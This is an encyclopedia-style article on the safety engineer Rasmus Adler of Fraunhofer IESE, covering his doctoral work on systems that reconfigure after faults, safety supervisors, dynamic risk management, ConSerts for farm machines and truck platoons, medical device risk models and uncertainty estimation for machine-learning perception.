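# Rasmus Adler: career and research in safety engineering at Fraunhofer IESE

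## Education, posts and current position

Rasmus Adler is a German computer scientist who works on the safety of software-controlled machines such as cars, medical devices and farm machines. Since 2006 he has worked at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Kaiserslautern, where he became program manager for autonomous systems and standardization officer. His profession is safety engineering, which involves finding out how a technical system could hurt people, designing it so that it very probably will not, and gathering evidence of its safety before it goes on sale.

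Machine learning drew safety engineers into the debates about AI safety. A carmaker that uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians still has to show that the car is safe, and the established rules offered little help. Peter Liggesmeyer, the director of Fraunhofer IESE, wrote in the institute's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2019 / 2020*, that the standards of the time advised against AI components in safety-critical applications, and that engineers would need new methods because machine learning was coming anyway.

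Adler's research mostly concerns AI inside particular products, but researchers who study the most capable general-purpose models have also borrowed from safety engineering. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies STPA, a method that grew out of the work of the American safety researcher Nancy Leveson, to such models. Adler draws on the same tradition. *Engineering a sustainable world by enhancing the scope of systems of systems* (Adler, Elberzhager and Balduf, 2024) cites Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* for its hierarchy of control loops, which includes legislatures, regulators, insurers and courts as well as machines.

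### The institute

Fraunhofer IESE belongs to the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a German organisation for applied research with 76 institutes and facilities. The institute develops methods for building software and the systems that contain it, and much of its work is for companies. In its self-description, *The Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering IESE*, it says it has carried out well over 2,000 customer projects in fields including health, farming and defence.

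*Autonomous Systems*, the Fraunhofer IESE web page for the program that Adler manages, gives some examples of that work. The institute and the sensor manufacturer SICK developed a way to reuse software blocks in safety-critical sensors. The institute also helped Hitachi with safeguards for mobile robots in logistics, with the aim of making the robots more efficient. Liggesmeyer has shared the management of the institute with Jörg Dörr, the scientific director, since November 2025, according to Aviation & Defence Universe's *Jörg Dörr Joins the Institute Management Team*.

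### What safety engineers do

Safety engineers produce a series of documents, each of which provides input for the next. The main ones are a hazard and risk analysis, fault trees and a safety concept. Adler and colleagues use the example of truck platooning, in which trucks drive in a convoy, close enough for each to save fuel by driving in the slipstream of the truck ahead.

Engineers start with the hazard and risk analysis, in which they list what could go wrong and injure someone, and rate each item. The obvious hazard here is that the leading truck brakes hard and the follower runs into it. For road vehicles, the rating follows ISO 26262, the international standard on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electronics and software working correctly or failing harmlessly. The rating depends on how severe the injuries would be, how often the situation arises and whether a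 driver could still prevent the accident. A driver a few metres behind another truck can do very little, so the rating is strict. The analysis ends with the safety goal that the follower must always keep enough distance to stop.

A fault tree then works backwards from the accident to its possible causes. The follower might brake too weakly or too late. Suppose it brakes too late only if the leader's radio message fails to arrive and its own radar also misses the leader's braking. If each failure happens on one trip in ten thousand, and the two are independent, both happen on the same trip about once in a hundred million trips. That result depends heavily on the failures being independent. A shared power supply could knock out radio and radar together, so much of the analysis is a search for such common causes.

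The safety concept sets out the measures that will meet the goal, such as a second sensor, a monitor that widens the gap when the radio link drops, or a minimum distance. To fix the distance, engineers need to know how hard each truck can brake. Let *v* be the common speed, *t* the delay before the follower starts braking, *a* the follower's deceleration and *b* the leader's. As long as the leader brakes at least as hard as the follower, the gap must be no smaller than

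*v* · *t* + *v*² / (2*a*) − *v*² / (2*b*)

which is the distance the follower covers before its brakes act, plus the difference between the two stopping distances. Take some illustrative numbers: 80 kilometres per hour, a delay of half a second, and a follower that decelerates at 5 metres per second squared. If the leader might manage 8, the trucks need about 30 metres. If the leader can in fact manage only 5, then 11 metres would be enough. A follower that knows nothing about the leader has to assume the stronger brakes. Adler and colleagues describe this as the conventional approach: keep the design simple, assume the worst case, and accept that the system is inefficient whenever the worst case is absent. Much of Adler's later research tries to recover the lost metres without losing the safety.

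The last step in the chain is the assurance case, or safety case, a structured argument that a claim about the system is true, with its evidence and assumptions stated so that others can check it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI agent safety, describes ISO 26262 as encouraging explicit safety cases and traceability from each requirement to its tests. The survey presents it alongside ISO 21448, a standard for harm caused by the limits of a function or by foreseeable misuse. ISO 21448 applies, for example, when a camera system works exactly as built but fails to recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing.

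Machine learning makes that second sort of failure much more common, and it strains the whole chain. In the 2019 Fraunhofer IESE blog post *Autonomous or merely highly automated*, Adler distinguishes automation from autonomy by whether people know for sure how a system will behave in a given situation. If they do, the system is automated; otherwise, it is autonomous. Engineers can identify a defect in an automated system as a departure from its program. But an autonomous system can make a decision that turns out badly even when every part is in order, and a fault tree has no obvious place for such a decision.

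In an interview for the annual report, Adler told Fraunhofer IESE that engineers would like to check every critical situation explicitly, but that nobody knows all the critical situations in driving. He said research can reduce the risk of wrong decisions and estimate it better, but some risk will always remain, and how much of it people should accept is not a technical question. He added that neither UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products then in preparation, nor a white paper from the car industry gave a concrete answer.

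### From student to program manager

Adler studied applied computer science, according to his author biography on the Fraunhofer IESE blog. Neither that biography nor his profile at ICT-AGRI-FOOD, a European research network for digital farming, includes the university or year of his first degree. His doctorate is from Kaiserslautern, but he may have taken his first degree elsewhere.

According to his biography on the blog, Adler was employed at Fraunhofer IESE from 2006. According to his ICT-AGRI-FOOD profile, he began working on the safety of software-intensive systems that same year and did his doctorate as a scholarship holder. The two accounts are consistent if he held the scholarship at the institute, but neither includes this detail.

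An early trace of Adler's doctoral work is *Model-Based Development of an Adaptive Vehicle Stability Control System* (Adler, Schaefer and Schüle, 2008), a set of slides presented at a workshop in Berlin on 14 March 2008. Stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding, and the version in the slides adapts while running to faults and changes in the environment. The slides are on the website of DASMOD, a research cluster that received money from the state of Rhineland-Palatinate and included Fraunhofer IESE and the University of Kaiserslautern. The cluster could conceivably have funded the scholarship, but no document connects the two, and the funder remains unknown.

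Adler received a Dr.-Ing., the German doctorate in engineering, from the University of Kaiserslautern in 2013. The thesis, *A model-based approach for exploring the space of adaptation behaviors* (Adler, 2013), is about choosing in advance the configurations between which a system may switch after a fault. Fraunhofer Verlag published the 178-page thesis as volume 47 in the institute's series of doctoral theses. Neither the library record nor the publisher's listing includes the examiners.

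After his doctorate, Adler worked for several years as a project leader and safety expert. According to his ICT-AGRI-FOOD profile, he supported industrial and research projects and learned the safety standards for cars, automation technology, railways and medical technology. He specialised in model-based safety engineering. In this approach, engineers keep the hazard analysis, fault trees and safety concept as models linked to the product design, so that a design change shows up in the safety documents, whereas with separate text documents someone has to notice the connection. Adler helped companies fit such models into their existing development processes. According to Fraunhofer IESE, he also coordinated work on machines that measure the risk of their own planned behaviour while they run.

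His biographies do not include the date he became program manager. He was appointed by 13 December 2019, when he used the title in the blog post, and after 2013 if the biography is in chronological order. He held the post in October 2021, when a press release on the science news service idw also named him as project leader of LOPAAS, a joint project with the University of York on the safety of autonomous vehicles. He still had the title in April 2022, when it appeared on the first slide of his talk *Nachhaltige Landwirtschaft durch KI und autonome Systeme* (Adler, 2022). The talk was about farm machines that weed, sow, spread fertiliser, or feed and milk animals.

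Adler's second title, standardization officer, appears in his biography in a January 2024 paper he wrote with colleagues, again without a starting date. According to his biography at Fraunhofer IESE, he joined standards committees because existing safety standards made no provision for machines that manage risk during operation.

### What the program manager manages

A program manager at Fraunhofer IESE is responsible for a theme that spans departments. An autonomous field robot, for example, needs people who can write requirements, design software architecture, analyse data and argue for safety, and these people work in different parts of the institute. According to the 2024 biography, Adler "orchestrates the departments" in their research on autonomous systems. He also starts collaborations with other organisations and contributes to standards for dependable autonomous systems and AI.

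The 2024 paper, for example, involved Frank Elberzhager from the software architecture department and Florian Balduf from the department for embedded systems, the computers inside larger devices. It grew out of DynaSoS, a project in which 38 experts reviewed literature and held interviews and workshops across several industries to draw up a research agenda for large networks of independently run systems. Adler and colleagues reported that industry experts often raised incentives, regulation and money as obstacles before technology.

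Jan Reich has headed the safety engineering department since 2024, a separate job from Adler's. According to Fraunhofer IESE's page *Jan Reich*, the department works on methods to assure, validate and monitor the safety of new systems, mainly autonomous ones, many of which contain machine learning. Reich was previously an expert scientist at the institute and coordinated the framework for safety arguments in VVM, a German project on approving highly automated cars.

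Reich was still head of the department on 2 December 2026, when idw published *Fraunhofer IESE Accelerates Safe and Secure Software Updates for Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026). The release announces Mod2SDV, a project on cars that receive new software throughout their lives. At present, a change can force engineers to redo safety work that the change did not affect. Reich's department wants to identify automatically which evidence still holds after an update and which tests need repeating.

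### Position in late 2026

The most recent dated source on Adler himself is *Autonome Systeme gegen Fachkräftemangel* (Molketin, January 2026), which announced an online seminar on 16 January at which he would introduce companies to autonomous systems as a remedy for staff shortages. The seminar was part of autoWert, a project of Fraunhofer IESE, its sister institute IEM and the labour research institute ifaa on what companies need before they can use such systems. The announcement describes Adler as a research partner and an expert on autonomous systems but gives no job title. Half a year earlier, the program of ESREL & SRA-E (2025), a European conference on safety and risk, listed him under Fraunhofer IESE.

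Dated sources document his affiliation with Fraunhofer IESE up to January 2026 and his two titles up to January 2024. A profile from bidt, a Bavarian institute for research on digital change, *Dr.-Ing. Rasmus Adler*, also lists him as program manager, but it is undated and so does not show whether he held that post after January 2024. He probably still held both posts in late 2026, although the dated evidence for the titles was by then almost three years old.

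It is also unclear whether Adler is involved in the institute's newest initiative in his field. Liggesmeyer is trying to establish "Autonomics", a scientific discipline devoted to autonomous systems in every area of application, and the institute held a workshop on it in Berlin in March 2026. Fraunhofer IESE's *Workshop in Berlin Brings Experts Together* credits Liggesmeyer with starting the initiative and does not mention Adler.

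## Doctoral research on systems that reconfigure after faults

Adler's doctoral research was about what a machine should do when one of its parts fails. Many machines can switch off, but a car in the middle of a bend cannot, and installing every sensor and computer twice is expensive. In their 2008 paper on vehicle stability control, Adler and colleagues ruled out both shutdown and full duplication for cars and argued for graceful degradation, in which the system continues with whatever still works. Engineers call a system fail-operational if it can still provide an essential function after a fault.

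One example is the sensor for the yaw rate, the speed at which a car turns about its vertical axis. Stability control needs this value to detect a skid. If the sensor fails, as Adler, Schaefer and colleagues (2007), in *From Model-Based Design to Formal Verification of Adaptive Embedded Systems*, point out, the system can approximate the yaw rate from the steering angle and the speed. In the simplest textbook model of a car, the formula is

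yaw rate ≈ *v* · tan(*δ*) / *L*

where *v* is the speed, *δ* the angle of the front wheels and *L* the distance between the axles. A car with axles 2.7 metres apart, travelling at 54 kilometres per hour with its front wheels turned by 2 degrees, yaws at about 11 degrees per second. The formula holds only while the tyres grip, so the estimate is a weaker substitute for the sensor. But it needs no extra hardware, because the car already measures steering angle and wheel speed. Trapp, Adler and colleagues (2007), in *Runtime adaptation in safety-critical automotive systems*, call this implicit redundancy.

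The difficulty is the number of combinations. If each of ten modules has three configurations, the whole system has up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049. According to the published description of Adler's thesis, an electronic stability program (ESP) has more than 10⁷² possible configurations. Even testing every configuration separately would not be enough, because the system can also fail while switching between them. Trapp and colleagues concluded that a safety-critical system must not adapt freely, because it could then behave in ways nobody predicted. They wanted engineers to model and check all the adaptation at design time.

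### The MARS method

Adler worked with a modelling method called MARS (Methodologies and Architectures for Runtime Adaptive Systems). Its central idea appears in the doctoral thesis of Mario Trapp, a colleague at Fraunhofer IESE. Trapp is now executive director of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS), according to the institute's undated *Authors* page.

In *Modeling the adaptation behavior of adaptive embedded systems*, Trapp (2005) attached a description of quality to the data that components exchange. A component can then determine how to adapt using only what arrives at its own interface. Trapp applied the approach at Bosch during the development of its ESP and reported that the basic concepts became part of Bosch's development process. This is good evidence that the approach was practical, although it is the inventor's own account.

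The 2007 paper explains MARS using the example of a building that controls its own lights. The building has four modules: occupancy detection, light control, a lamp and an alarm. The light should be off in an empty room, and the alarm should sound if someone is in the room without permission.

An engineer starts with the signals. Each signal has a data type and a quality type. For the occupancy signal, the data is whether anyone is in the room, and the quality is a mode that shows how the module detected this, such as "camera" or "motion". A mode can have attributes, such as the sensor's sensitivity for the motion mode. Adler and colleagues decided against a single measure of quality for all signals, such as relative error, which makes little sense for a yes-or-no signal.

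The engineer then gives each module its configurations. The occupancy module has five: it can rely on the camera, on transponders, on the motion detector or on entries and exits, or it can be off. Each configuration has a guard, a condition on the quality of the incoming signals. Several guards can hold at once, so each configuration also has a priority, and the module uses the highest-priority configuration whose guard holds. Each configuration also has influence rules, which set the quality of the outgoing signal.

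Suppose the camera breaks. The quality of its signal changes to unavailable, and the guard of the camera configuration no longer holds. The motion signal is still available, so the guard of the motion configuration holds and the module switches to motion detection in the next cycle. If no other guard held, the module would go to "off". An influence rule changes the quality of the occupancy signal from "camera" to "motion". The light control module needs no information about the camera. Its designer knows that a motion detector misses people who sit still, and could keep the light on longer after the last movement.

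Information about quality can also flow in the opposite direction to the data. For instance, the lamp receives commands and sends information about its condition back to the module that controls it, so the module can adapt to a broken lamp in the same way as to a broken sensor.

In the slides on vehicle stability control from 2008, Adler and colleagues apply the method to a car. The component that calculates the yaw rate has six configurations:

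| Configuration | What its guard requires |
|---|---|
| Measured | a working yaw-rate sensor |
| Steering-based | the steering angle, and a car speed taken from the wheels with a low probability of slip |
| Front-wheel-based | the speeds of both front wheels and the steering angle |
| Rear-wheel-based | the speeds of both rear wheels |
| Acceleration-based | a measured sideways acceleration, and a car speed taken either from the forward acceleration or from wheels that are unlikely to be slipping |
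| Off | nothing |

These guards draw heavily on physics. The steering-based estimate is poor when the wheels slip, so its guard rules out slip as far as possible. The acceleration-based estimate derives the car's yaw rate from its sideways acceleration, but the car can also derive sideways acceleration from yaw rate. If both sensors failed, two components could each derive their value from the other's, so the guard accepts only a measured acceleration.

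### Checking that the switching stops

Because guards depend on signals from other modules, one adaptation can trigger another. No central controller coordinates these adaptations. Each module reads what its neighbours produced in the previous cycle, so a change spreads through the system step by step. Usually the adaptations stop after a few steps, but they may also keep triggering one another in a loop.

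Two modules can keep switching configurations forever even if nothing outside them changes. For example, modules A and B might each have a main and a backup configuration. A uses its backup whenever B was in its main configuration in the previous cycle, and B uses its backup whenever A was in its backup in the previous cycle. If both start in their main configurations, A switches to backup, then B does, then A returns to main, then B does, and the sequence repeats.

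A system is stable if this cannot happen. In the 2007 paper, the condition is a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system behaves over time:

AG(G *φ*ᵢₙ → FG *φ*ₛₒ)

Here *φ*ᵢₙ means that the inputs stay the same for one time step, and *φ*ₛₒ means that the internal state and outputs do. A stands for "on every possible path", G for "always from now on" and F for "at some point". The formula requires that whenever the inputs remain constant from some moment on, the internal state and outputs eventually stop changing permanently.

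Engineers can test such a formula with a model checker, a program that covers every state a model can reach. Schneider, Schüle and Trapp had already used model checkers on adaptation models of this kind in *Verifying the Adaptation Behavior of Embedded Systems* (2006). But the standard procedure is slow at checking stability because it repeats an inner calculation at every step of an outer one.

The 2007 paper describes a faster method, which represents the system as a graph with a point for every state and an arrow for every possible step. The method removes the arrows along which an input changes and those that lead from a state back to itself. The remaining arrows are changes that the system makes while its inputs are constant. The system is unstable if an endless route along these arrows starts from any state it can reach, and stable otherwise. For modules A and B, the remaining arrows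 connect four states in a ring.

In the building example, which has about 1.5 × 10²⁰ reachable states, the standard procedure took 130 seconds and the new one less than a second. The stability control system, which has 28 components with 70 configurations between them, was much harder to check, even though it has fewer reachable states, about 5 × 10¹⁸. The standard procedure could not finish within an hour, and the new one took 1,723 seconds, almost half an hour. Adler and colleagues explained that for most properties the checker can leave out irrelevant parts of the model, whereas stability involves the complete system. Checking much larger systems would probably have required further simplification.

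They also checked some less demanding properties: that no component gets stuck in "off", that every component can always reach each of its configurations, that it is always in one of them, and that no configuration is merely transient. The checks together took less than three minutes and revealed a flaw in the initial design. The front-wheel-based configuration never lasted for more than one cycle, because other components' reactions made the yaw-rate component switch to the steering-based one. Adler and colleagues thought this might not be dangerous, but the configuration was of no real use to drivers, and the engineers would have had trouble discovering this by reading the specification.

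These checks concern only the switching. A stable system may still switch to an estimate of the yaw rate that is too inaccurate to brake a wheel with, so engineers have to test the estimate's accuracy with vehicle models and driving tests. MARS does help them work out how often the car would depend on each estimate. They can convert a MARS model into a type of fault tree and use the failure rates of sensors and actuators to calculate the probability that a given configuration becomes active.

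### The collaborators

Much of this work came out of EVAS, a project within the DASMOD research cluster. According to DASMOD's *EVAS* page, the project started in October 2005 and was due to run until the end of 2007. Adler and Trapp took part for Fraunhofer IESE, which contributed the modelling tool. Tobias Schüle belonged to the Reactive Systems Group at the University of Kaiserslautern, which contributed the model checker, Averest. By August 2007 the project had a working demonstrator, ConceptCar, and could generate production code for its traction control.

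A model checker cannot read a MARS model directly, and Ina Schaefer, of the university's Software Technology Group, worked on the layer between the two. Schaefer and Poetzsch-Heffter (2006), in *Using Abstraction in Modular Verification of Synchronous Adaptive Systems*, gave adaptive systems a precise mathematical form that separates what a module calculates from how it adapts. In the building example, the checker took about one second to construct its internal model from the adaptation part alone, compared with 92 seconds with the calculations included.

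In *Slicing for Model Reduction in Adaptive Embedded Systems Development* (2008), Schaefer and Arnd Poetzsch-Heffter also presented a method for removing the parts of a model that do not affect the property being checked. For the stability control system, the most thorough version reduced the average number of variables from 232 to 38. The average time to check the fail-safe properties of the main controllers fell from 263 seconds to 12.

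Slicing makes checking faster, but engineers designing the system still had too many configurations to handle. *Component-based modeling and verification of dynamic adaptation in safety-critical embedded systems* (Adler, Schaefer, Trapp and Poetzsch-Heffter, 2010) addresses this by grouping components. Engineers treat a group as a single component and reduce its many configurations to a few. For example, three components with four configurations each have 64 combinations, which an engineer might summarise as "full", "reduced" and "off". Five such groups then have 3⁵, or 243, combinations instead of 64⁵, which is more than a billion.

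### Choosing which configurations to build

With MARS, engineers could describe and check a set of configurations, but they still had to decide which configurations were worth having. Adler's thesis is about that decision. Each configuration costs money and offers different features, so a manufacturer wants the set that best balances utility and cost. Adler writes that existing methods could identify only some of the valid configurations, so engineers could not tell whether they had missed better ones.

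The thesis makes five contributions, which together cover the process from the first model to the finished system. Engineers use Adler's modelling language to record what makes a configuration reasonable. For instance, it makes little sense to estimate the yaw rate from the wheels while the yaw-rate sensor works perfectly. An automated analysis then finds all the reasonable configurations.

To choose among configurations, engineers need to know what the system will encounter. Adler's third contribution is a language for modelling the environment, with analyses that use the models to select configurations. These include Markov models, which give the probability of moving from one situation to another. A backup is more useful for a sensor that often fails than for one that rarely does. The fourth contribution is a way to implement a system that switches between the selected configurations while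 it runs, and the fifth is a guide to applying these methods when the utility and cost objectives come from a real product.

For hardware, the selection ends with a Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats on both utility and cost. For example, one set of sensors and configurations might keep stability control working in 99 per cent of faults and cost 40 euros per car, while a second manages 97 per cent for 25 euros and a third 96 per cent for 30 euros. The third is not on the front, because the second is both better and cheaper. The first two are, and the choice between them depends on how much the manufacturer will pay for the extra two percentage points.

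Adler evaluated the approach in three case studies: an electronic stability control system, a vehicle stability control system and an emergency call system. The evaluation aimed to identify all the optimal configurations, select among them by utility and cost, and implement the selection. Adler's abstract does not quantify the savings. The result depends on the engineers' estimates, since a wrong failure rate or an unrealistic model of the environment would lead the analysis to the wrong set.

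A more basic limit, which Adler accepted deliberately, is that engineers must define every configuration in advance. Otherwise they could not predict how the system adapts and show at design time that it will behave safely. If something unforeseen happens, the system can only choose from these configurations, and none of them may be suitable. The approach also assumes that someone knows all the modules beforehand. This is reasonable for the stability control of one car model, but a truck that joins a convoy may meet trucks from other manufacturers, with brakes and sensors its designers have never seen. Nobody can list all the joint configurations of such a convoy before the trucks leave the factory. Adler's later work on dynamic risk management deals with machines that have to assess such situations while they run.

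## Autonomous machines that assess risk while running

Adler wrote on the Fraunhofer IESE blog in 2019 that people know how an automated system will behave in a given situation, but cannot be sure how an autonomous one will. A car that brakes whenever its radar measures less than ten metres to an obstacle is automated, while one that uses a neural network to identify pedestrians is autonomous, because nobody can work out every output of the network in advance.

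The definition does not depend on whether the machine acts alone. Adler thinks many complex tasks require information from other machines, so he counts a networked vehicle as an "open" autonomous system. Oddly, a system would stop being autonomous if engineers learned to predict it, even if the system itself did not change. But the definition is useful to a safety engineer because it identifies the machines for which the usual safety arguments fail.

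Adler argues that because people do not monitor an autonomous machine, they cannot be responsible for what it does from moment to moment. The machine cannot bear moral responsibility either, so its builders have to make it dependable. They can argue that an automated system is dependable by tracing its behaviour in detail, but they cannot do this for an autonomous system, which by definition they do not fully understand. Adler therefore wants to use the part they do not understand only for functions on which safety does not depend. A monitor checks the AI's behaviour and keeps it within safe limits. Because the monitor is automated rather than autonomous, engineers can understand it and argue that it works. In 2019 Adler considered this the only way to make autonomous systems demonstrably dependable "as things stand today".

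A human could also do the monitoring, as drivers do in cars with simple assistance systems. At level 3 of SAE J3016, the car industry's scale of automation, drivers may look away but must take over when the car asks them to. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) points out that drivers may need more time to grasp the situation than the car's sensors can give them. The paper favors taking the driver out of the loop completely and leaving the monitoring to a machine.

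### Safety supervisors

Adler developed this idea with Daniel Schneider and Patrik Feth, two colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE. An early joint paper was *Safety Engineering for Autonomous Vehicles* (Adler, Feth and Schneider, 2016). In 2017 the three proposed a framework for designing safety supervisors, simpler components that check what a complex component plans to do. They hoped a supervisor would avoid the need to test an AI-controlled vehicle thoroughly enough to argue that it is safe, which is very hard. Researchers can swap the solution for one part of the framework and compare the results. As an example, the three described a supervisor based on ISO 22839, a standard for systems that reduce the severity of frontal collisions.

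A simple supervisor might use the time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If the gap is 20 metres and closes at 5 metres per second, the time to collision is 4 seconds. The supervisor could, for example, let the AI drive above 3 seconds and brake below 1.5 seconds. A higher braking threshold makes the car safer in some situations but causes more unnecessary braking, which annoys passengers and can surprise the driver behind.

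Other researchers also used this division of labour. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) describes a fault-tolerant driving system with one channel for normal driving and another for the supervisor.

The supervisor needs some measure of danger, which Adler's group worked on next. Safety engineers normally assess risk during development, but in dynamic risk assessment the machine does part of this work while it runs. In *A Context-Aware, Confidence-Disclosing and Fail-Operational Dynamic Risk Assessment Architecture*, Feth, Adler and Schneider (2018) wanted such an assessment to take the surroundings into account, indicate the confidence in its result, and continue after a fault. They demonstrated all three properties by calculating measures of collision risk for cars. The ability to continue after a fault resembles Adler's doctoral work. For example,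 if a car can no longer measure the speed of the vehicle ahead, it cannot calculate the time to collision, but it can still use the distance.

A machine with a supervisor still needs the rest of safety engineering. In another paper, Feth, Adler and colleagues (2018) described three tasks for engineers of highly automated vehicles and illustrated them with an industry case. Engineers first specify safe behaviour, then deal with functions that are not good enough to achieve it, and finally make sure that faults in electronics or software do not undermine it.

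Feth, Akram and colleagues (2018) took a very different approach to measuring risk in *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Vehicles of Higher Automation Levels by Deep Learning*. They trained a neural network to assess the risk of a driving situation from front stereo camera images. Adler was not an author. Such a network might recognise dangers that a formula misses, but it is not the understandable monitor that Adler's argument requires.

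Feth completed his doctorate in Kaiserslautern in 2019 with the thesis *Dynamic Behavior Risk Assessment for Autonomous Systems* (Feth, 2020). Schneider was still at Fraunhofer IESE when he wrote the 2024 overview with Reich, Adler and Liggesmeyer.

### Dynamic risk management

The 2024 overview combines these ideas under the name dynamic risk management. The machine must continually assess how dangerous the current situation is, which Schneider and colleagues call dynamic risk assessment, and what it can safely do at the moment, which they call dynamic capability assessment. A third component uses both assessments to adjust settings such as the maximum speed or the minimum distance. The normal driving function remains in place and may have its own safety rules, but the machine can adapt numbers in those rules that engineers would otherwise fix during development.

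To assess risk, the machine observes certain features of the situation, predicts how they will change and rates the result. The same fault can be dangerous in one place and harmless in another. For example, a robot with weak brakes might continue slowly through an empty yard but should stop if people are around.

Feth's thesis used measures of how severe a collision would be and how well the car could still control the situation. He wanted them to work almost anywhere, so he left out the weather, the road layout, traffic rules and how road users react to one another. Reich and Trapp added such influences in a framework called SINADRA, which uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them. For example, a car stuck behind a slow truck is more likely to change lanes, so the network can raise the estimated risk before the car starts to do so.

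For capabilities, the overview recommends conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, which Schneider and Trapp presented in 2013. A ConSert contains several possible guarantees, each with the conditions under which it holds. Experts or an authorised body check the underlying safety argument in advance. During operation, the machines only have to determine which conditions are true and pass the resulting guarantees on to one another.

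Schneider and colleagues use the example of a baler, a farm machine that presses hay or straw into bales and can control the tractor that pulls it. The baler's manufacturer does not know which tractor a farmer will use or how reliable its steering is, so it writes its requirements for the tractor into the ConSert. When the farmer connects the two machines, the tractor provides its guarantees and the baler calculates what it can safely do, such as how fast to drive. The baler is responsible for the whole combination, because two machines that are safe separately may not be safe together.

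Trucks in a convoy could use the same method. In a hypothetical example, both trucks drive at 80 kilometres per hour, and the follower starts to brake 0.2 seconds after the leader. The platooning formula given earlier then gives the gap, with a delay of 0.2 seconds instead of half a second.

| What the follower knows | Leader's deceleration | Follower's deceleration | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
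| Nothing about the leader | up to 8 m/s² | 5 m/s² | about 23 m |
| The leader will not exceed 5.5 m/s² | up to 5.5 m/s² | 5 m/s² | about 9 m |
| The same, but the follower's own brakes are worn | up to 5.5 m/s² | 4 m/s² | about 21 m |

With a single number from the leader, the follower can shorten the gap by 14 metres, but it also has to know the condition of its own brakes, and the leader's number has to be right. If the leader promised to brake at no more than 5.5 m/s² but braked at 8 m/s², a follower 9 metres behind would hit it after about two seconds, at a speed difference of about 27 kilometres per hour. The leader therefore has to give a guarantee that someone has checked, and the follower should go back to 23 metres as soon as the conditions for the guarantee no longer hold.

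ConSerts require someone to foresee every variant, as did the configurations in Adler's thesis, which engineers had to fix at design time. In the overview, Schneider and colleagues present dynamic risk management as a vision and a framework for existing methods. They include no new experiment and write that work on the complete system has only begun.

### Medical devices

Hospitals have a similar problem to truck convoys, because staff connect devices that nobody designed as one system. Adler worked on this with Fábio Leite, a doctoral student in Kaiserslautern, starting with *Safety Assurance for Autonomous and Collaborative Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Leite, Adler and Feth, 2017).

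The later papers use the example of patient-controlled analgesia, in which patients press a button to receive a dose of painkiller from a pump. Too much of an opioid can slow a patient's breathing dangerously. Monitors can sound an alarm or stop the pump, but fixed limits for a few vital signs work poorly for some patients, and staff may receive more alarms than they can handle.

In *Dynamic Risk Management for Cooperative Autonomous Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), Leite, Schneider and Adler used information about the patient and the safety properties of the connected devices to adjust the system continuously. They tested the approach in a simulation and examined how sensitive the results were to changes in the inputs. In *Dynamic Risk Assessment Enabling Automated Interventions for Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), they built the risk model as a Bayesian network that also accounts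 for equipment changes, such as a nurse adding a heart rate sensor or replacing one with a less reliable model.

An example with invented numbers shows why the equipment matters. Suppose 1 per cent of patients are breathing too slowly at a given moment, and a sensor detects 95 per cent of them but also raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of the other patients. When the sensor raises an alarm, the probability that the patient is breathing too slowly is only about 16 per cent, so a pump that stopped at every alarm would usually withhold pain relief needlessly. If a second, independent sensor with a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent also raises an alarm, the probability rises to about 63 per cent, which makes stopping the pump much easier to justify.

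Leite and his colleagues evaluated the 2019 model in a simulated clinical environment. Simulation is a sensible first step when the drug involved can kill, but it cannot show whether the model's probabilities are right for real patients.

### When the supervisor relies on machine learning

The main objection to safety supervisors is that they also depend on perception. If a supervisor relies on the same neural network as the AI it monitors, and that network fails to recognise a pedestrian, neither the AI nor the supervisor will brake.

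Engineers can give the supervisor separate sensors, such as radar, which can measure the distance to an obstacle without machine learning. But a supervisor that assesses risk as a person would must also identify the obstacle and predict what it might do next, and Schneider and colleagues accept that this often requires AI.

Adler and his colleagues therefore want the machine to estimate how likely its perception is to be wrong and to behave more cautiously when that probability is high. The estimate can come from an "uncertainty wrapper", a method that Michael Kläs of Fraunhofer IESE helped to develop. The wrapper adds an uncertainty estimate to each result of an existing model. In traffic sign recognition, for example, it accounts for three sources of error: the model may be wrong even under good conditions, the image may be poor, or the car may be somewhere the model was not meant for.

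The estimate has to be based on statistics, because a neural network's own confidence can be badly wrong. In a simple case, engineers might test a model on 3,000 independent images taken in fog and find no errors. They could then say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate in such fog is below about 1 in 1,000. If they tested only 300 images and found no errors, the limit would be about 1 in 100. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *Automotive & Mobility* page, the wrapper has also been applied to an existing AI component at the engineering company IAV.

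*Handling Uncertainties of Data-Driven Models in Compliance with Safety Constraints* (Kläs, Adler and colleagues, 2021) addresses the next step, deciding what the machine should do with the estimate. In a second paper on this question, *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022), Groß, Adler and colleagues compared several ways of building a system that adapts to uncertainty. They used a distance controller for a vehicle platoon and measured how much closer the vehicles could drive in different situations.

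In the truck example, a camera might classify the road as dry with a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. On a wet road, the follower might brake at only 4 metres per second squared, and a gap of 9 metres would be too short. A cautious follower would assume the road is wet whenever the uncertainty is above a fixed limit. Groß and colleagues concluded that the limit can vary with the situation, so that a system accepts more uncertainty when the danger is smaller. This allows it to perform better than with a fixed limit.

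This answers the objection well for errors of a known kind. But Schneider and colleagues report that the estimated uncertainty is often so high that the machine would react too often. One remedy is to combine several successive images, but its benefit is limited because ten images of the same fog bank may all contain the same error.

Unknown kinds of error are harder to handle because a wrapper can only account for conditions that someone thought to test. Fraunhofer IKS's *Uncertainty Estimation for (High-Risk) AI Systems* notes that many uncertainties go unrecognised in everyday use and so are left out of safety decisions. Another method compares a machine's incoming data with its training data and treats unfamiliar data as a warning, but the model can still make errors on a scene that looks familiar.

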